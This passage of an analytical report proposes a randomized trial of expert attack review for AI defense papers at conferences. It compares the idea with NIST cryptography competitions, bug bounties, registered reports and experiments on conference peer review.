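1. The first term in the square brackets is 1.96 × √0.495 ≈ 1.379.
2. The second is 0.84 × √0.45 ≈ 0.564.
3. Their sum, squared and divided by 0.30², is 1.943² ÷ 0.09 ≈ 42.

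The trial would therefore need about 42 accepted papers in each group, or 84 in total. If conferences accept a quarter of defense submissions, that means 336 submissions. A conference that received 75 a year would need four or five years, but the three large machine-learning conferences could reach the number together in about 18 months at that rate. A smaller benefit would be much harder to detect:

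| Share broken after expert review | Accepted papers per group | Submissions in total |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 42 | 336 |
| 50% | 93 | 744 |
| 60% | 356 | 2,848 |

The organizers should pay independent attackers to spend the same number of hours on each accepted defense, without telling them which kind of review it had received. If the organizers relied on volunteers, the volunteers would mostly attack defenses from famous papers, and those from obscure papers would appear to survive. At 20 hours each, 84 defenses would take 1,680 hours. The reviewers could not do this work, since they would recognize the papers they had reviewed and might want to justify their decisions.

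Attackers would also miss some weaknesses. If they found only 80% of them, the measured rate would fall from 56% to 32% instead of from 70% to 40%, and the trial would need 66 papers per group instead of 42. Longer attacks would reduce this problem but cost more.

Each paper would need a testable claim, with a threat model and a threshold for what counts as a break, before anyone attacked it. Authors would also have to submit a frozen version of their code, or the trial could end in disputes like the one over Sabre. An expert might persuade authors to claim less, in which case a drop in breaks would partly reflect more modest claims. Published papers would still become more reliable. The organizers should record each claim before and after review so that readers can distinguish this effect from other improvements.

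Expert reviewers could also improve their results by rejecting nearly everything. To check for this, the organizers could attack a random sample of the rejected defenses from both groups. If the experts had rejected many defenses that survived the attacks, the organizers would have to decide whether fewer false claims were worth the loss of good papers.

A similar trial could test the checklist. A conference would require half of those submitting defenses, chosen at random, to complete it, then compare how many defenses from each half were later broken. This would take fewer resources than expert review, but the other half could still read the checklist. The trial would therefore measure the effect of requiring the checklist, not of publishing it.

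## What have similar reforms achieved elsewhere?

Nobody has run such a trial on AI defenses, but other fields have tried similar reforms and measured some of the results. Cryptographers attack new designs in public before anyone adopts them, and software companies pay bug bounties to outsiders who report security flaws. Some journals accept studies before the results are known, and machine-learning conferences have run randomized experiments on their own peer review.

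### NIST's cryptography competitions

NIST chose two widely used standards through public competitions: the AES cipher in 2000 and the SHA-3 hash function (which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint) in 2012. Teams submit a complete design with working code, which NIST publishes so that anyone can attack it. After each round, NIST drops some candidates, explains why in a report and lets the remaining teams make small changes to their designs. Fifteen ciphers entered the AES competition, and five reached the final.

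In 2016 NIST started a similar process for post-quantum cryptography, methods meant to withstand attack by a quantum computer. It received 69 proposals, according to Inside Quantum Technology. Each had to aim for a stated security level. At level 1, for example, breaking the design must take at least as much computing as trying every key of the 128-bit version of AES. An attack that takes much less computing refutes the claim that a design meets this level.

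Rainbow was one of the last three candidates for digital signatures. Its designers had slightly strengthened it for the third round after other researchers found that a known attack was more efficient than the designers had assumed. During that round, Ward Beullens, a cryptographer at IBM, published new attacks that made the level 1 version about a million times easier to break. The designers replied that its practical security was still greater than NIST required.

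Beullens (2022), in *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*, then described a simpler attack that recovers the secret key. The attacker makes a random guess and spends about three and a half hours on a calculation that succeeds if the guess was good. About one guess in 15 is good, so for the second-round version of Rainbow the average time is:

*15.06 guesses × 3.53 hours ≈ 53 hours*

Beullens estimated that the strengthened third-round version of Rainbow would take about 256 times as much work to break, or about a year and a half on the same laptop. That is still far less than security level 1 requires. NIST left Rainbow out of the standards it announced on 5 July 2022, and IBM Research's *Breaking Rainbow takes a weekend on a laptop* attributes the omission to the attack.

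NIST kept four encryption methods for a fourth round, including one called SIKE. On 30 July a message on NIST's public forum, *Key recovery attack on SIDH* (2022), drew attention to an attack by Castryck and Decru (2022) that broke SIKE's level 1 version in about an hour on a single processor core. A later version of their code took about ten minutes. Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, reported that the code also broke SIKE's strongest version in about 20 hours. Dustin Moody, a leader of NIST's project, told Quanta Magazine that the attack "came out of the blue". Of the four candidates, NIST decided to standardize only HQC.

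These cases are good evidence that open attack can stop a bad design before people depend on it, though it can take years. SIKE went through three rounds and more than four years of public analysis before the attack. If NIST had standardized it on 5 July, the attack would have come 25 days after it became a standard. There was no comparison group, so nobody knows how many weak designs a closed process would have let through.

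A successful attack is as easy to verify in cryptography as in research on image defenses, since anyone can check whether the recovered key works. But cryptographers have stronger reasons to attack. Rival teams benefit when a candidate is broken, and breaking a finalist brings much more recognition (Beullens's paper won an early-career award) than breaking a defense from one of several hundred papers.

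The biggest difference is that governments and companies wait for NIST's decision before they adopt a design. A machine-learning conference decides within months and doesn't choose one defense for everyone to use. The NIST model would fit better where an AI developer or standards body must choose among a few defenses against prompt injection and can delay the choice while outsiders attack the candidates.

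### Paying people to find mistakes

Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, examined three years of bug bounties for two web browsers:

| Browser | Total paid | Bounties | Share of patched flaws found through bounties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | about $580,000 | 501 | 28% |
| Firefox | about $570,000 | 190 | 24% |

The average payment was therefore about $1,200 for Chrome and $3,000 for Firefox. Finifter and colleagues concluded that the cost of both programs compared well with that of hiring full-time security researchers. So moderate payments can attract outsiders who find a substantial share of the known flaws. The study can't show how many flaws remained, or how many of the flaws outsiders reported would have been found later by the companies' own staff.

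A browser maker can confirm a reported flaw by reproducing it, much as a critic can confirm an attack on a defense. It also has a reason to keep paying bounties, because millions of people use the browser and the company can send them a repair. Many published defenses have no users or maintainers, so a bounty would be easier to justify for a defense that a company has deployed. However, a browser maker releases its software without waiting for the bounty's results and repairs it afterwards.

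Cryptographers have also offered prizes. Microsoft promised $50,000 to anyone who solved a challenge based on a deliberately small version of SIKE. Sutherland reported that Castryck and Decru's code solved it in less than five minutes. It is unclear whether the money helped prompt their work. Until they published, the unsolved challenge might have seemed like evidence that SIKE was secure.

The ERROR program, which researchers at the University of Bern started in 2024, applies bug bounties to published papers. It pays reviewers a fee to check influential papers, plus a bonus that increases with the seriousness of any errors they find. Unlike most contests on AI defenses, it pays reviewers even if they find no errors, so clean results also get recorded.

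ERROR asks authors for their consent and pays them to cooperate, which gives the reviewer access to data and code. But authors who suspect their work is weak can refuse, whereas attackers can test a defense without permission if its code is public. Many errors in the papers ERROR covers are also harder to confirm than a successful attack on a defense, since a dispute about a statistical method may depend on judgment. The check usually begins after other researchers have cited the paper for years. Because the program has no comparison group, it can't show whether the prospect of a paid check makes authors more careful.

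### Accepting studies before the results

In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan for a study before the researchers collect any data. If reviewers approve the plan, the journal guarantees publication whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the agreed methods. They can make only minor changes, with the editor's approval, but may add exploratory analyses afterwards. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, the journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013 and more than 300 journals now offer it.

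*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. Results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

*Preregistration in practice* describes two other comparisons in psychology, by Schäfer and Schwarz and by Toth and colleagues. Both included studies whose authors had registered a plan that no journal had reviewed. *Registered reports* covers a parapsychology journal that used an early version of the format, and counts individual statistical tests instead of papers.

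| Comparison | Share positive with a plan fixed in advance | Share positive in other studies |
|---|---|---|
| Schäfer and Schwarz | 64% | 79% |
| Toth and colleagues | 48% | 66% |
| Scheel and colleagues | 44% | 96% |
| Parapsychology journal | 8.4% | 28.4% |

A lower share of positive results is not necessarily a sign of better research. Let *t* be the share of hypotheses that are true and *w* the power of the studies. Suppose also that 5% of tests of false hypotheses come out positive by chance. If researchers publish everything:

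*share of positive results = t × w + (1 − t) × 0.05*

A 44% share means that about 52% of the hypotheses were true if the tests had 80% power, but about 87% if they had 50% power. The share alone therefore can't show whether many of the hypotheses were false or the tests often missed true ones. Researchers may also choose registered reports for riskier hypotheses. The share also varies between fields. *The Uptake of Preregistration* found that only 55.5% of 1,206 sports science papers with a hypothesis supported it, although just 10% of all the papers in its sample were preregistered.

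The 96% figure is also suspiciously high because, even if every hypothesis were true, studies with 80% power would support only 80% of them. Scheel and colleagues suggest that registered reports are less affected by selective publication and by practices that produce false positives, which plausibly explains at least part of the gap.

The parapsychology figures are more revealing, because most scientists doubt that the effects exist. If none of the effects exist, about 5% of the tests should have been positive by chance. The share was 8.4% in the registered reports (margin of error 4.0% to 16.8%), which is compatible with 5%, but 28.4% in the other papers (21.5% to 36.4%), which is too high. The lower share is probably closer to the truth here, though the comparison covers only 60 papers from one journal.

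*Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They gave the registered reports much higher marks for rigor and found no difference in novelty. But nobody assigned the formats at random, so more careful researchers may have been more likely to choose registered reports.

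For a defense paper, a positive result would usually mean that the defense withstood the authors' attacks. Careless testing makes this result more likely, because a weak attack can fail even against a poor defense, whereas a psychologist who recruits too few people is more likely to find no effect. If registered reports of defenses contained fewer successes, careless testing would therefore be an unlikely explanation, although the authors might have chosen worse ideas to test.

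Authors could publish a registered report even if they broke their own defense, but the format would not give outsiders a reason to attack the defense. Readers could still check the result much more easily than in psychology, where repeating a study usually means recruiting new participants. Nobody would have to wait for such a check before using the defense.

### Randomized experiments on conference review

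Machine-learning conferences have tested their own reviewing on a large scale. In 2014, NeurIPS gave about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the two committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process.

NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the two committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, compared with the 35% expected from random decisions at the same acceptance rate. About half the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other.

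Some of this disagreement is harmless. In a survey of the people in charge of the disputed papers, 48% of the responses described a borderline case with no real disagreement. In other cases, one committee found an incorrect proof or a faulty method that the other had missed. The conference rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because of what it considered a fatal flaw.

The experiment also shows why rejection may not keep a weak defense out of the literature. A rejected paper had a 14.9% chance of acceptance by the other committee. If an unchanged paper had the same independent chance at each of three further conferences, the chance that at least one would accept it would be:

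*1 − 0.851³ ≈ 38%*

One conference that introduced expert review might therefore send some weak defenses elsewhere instead of stopping them.

More consistent decisions would not necessarily be better. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly if both chose papers by the number of references. Similarly, two committees whose members have no experience with attacks might agree to accept the same broken defense.

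An experiment with planted errors measures accuracy more directly. Researchers wrote a paper for a leading AI conference and made three variants, each with a major error in one of its main contributions, according to NeurIPS's *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2025). *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw. If every reviewer had that chance of catching such an error, at least one of three independent reviewers would catch it about 4% of the time. But the variants all came from the same paper, so the rate could be very different for other papers.

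AI systems may do better. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. This is worrying for defense papers, whose most serious fault is often that they leave out an attack. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so it is unclear how much time reviewers would waste on them.

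Giving reviewers automatic advice has had modest effects. At ICLR 2025, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues randomly selected about half of nearly 45,000 reviews for feedback from a language model (*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, 2025). The feedback suggested clarifying vague comments, pointed out passages reviewers might have missed and flagged unprofessional remarks. Reviewers changed 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback and 9.4% of those in the control group. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% for papers with none, a difference that was not statistically significant.

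Two researchers who did not know which version was which preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 cases. But Thakkar and colleagues had chosen these cases from reviews whose writers adopted most of the advice. Reviews that changed after feedback also grew by an average of 80 words, and length alone can influence such judgments. In another randomized trial, described in the NeurIPS presentation, useless padding raised a review's average rating from 3.73 to 4.29 on a seven-point scale. The ICLR system was not meant to find new flaws in papers, and its trial did not measure whether reviewers caught more of them.

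AAAI, another large AI conference, went further and gave an AI-written review to all 22,977 papers that reached full review for its 2026 meeting. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) surveyed authors and committee members, who rated the AI reviews above human ones for finding technical errors. Only 13.8% of the committee members who responded said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper. Because every paper received an AI review, there was no comparison group to show whether the reviews led the conference to accept fewer flawed papers. Opinions of reviews are also unreliable evidence of their quality. In a study presented at the Peer Review Congress, authors gave an average score of 4.65 to reviews that recommended acceptance and 3.24 to those that recommended rejection.

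These experiments show that conferences can randomize thousands of reviews, but none of the large experiments followed the accepted papers to see which claims were false. That is difficult for machine-learning papers in general. It would be easier for defenses, because a successful attack shows that a defense's claim is false, but conferences would have to pay the attackers. People could also adopt a defense before the result is known, since authors often post their papers online before review.

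A trial also has to check whether reviewers follow its rules. ICML 2026 randomly assigned some reviewers to a ban on language models and others to a policy that allowed limited use. Kim and colleagues found almost no difference in acceptance rates, which were 27.0% and 26.5%. In an anonymous survey, however, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the other policy reported a prohibited use. In a trial of attack-expert review, some experts might likewise only read the paper, so the organizers would need to record who attacked the code and for how long.
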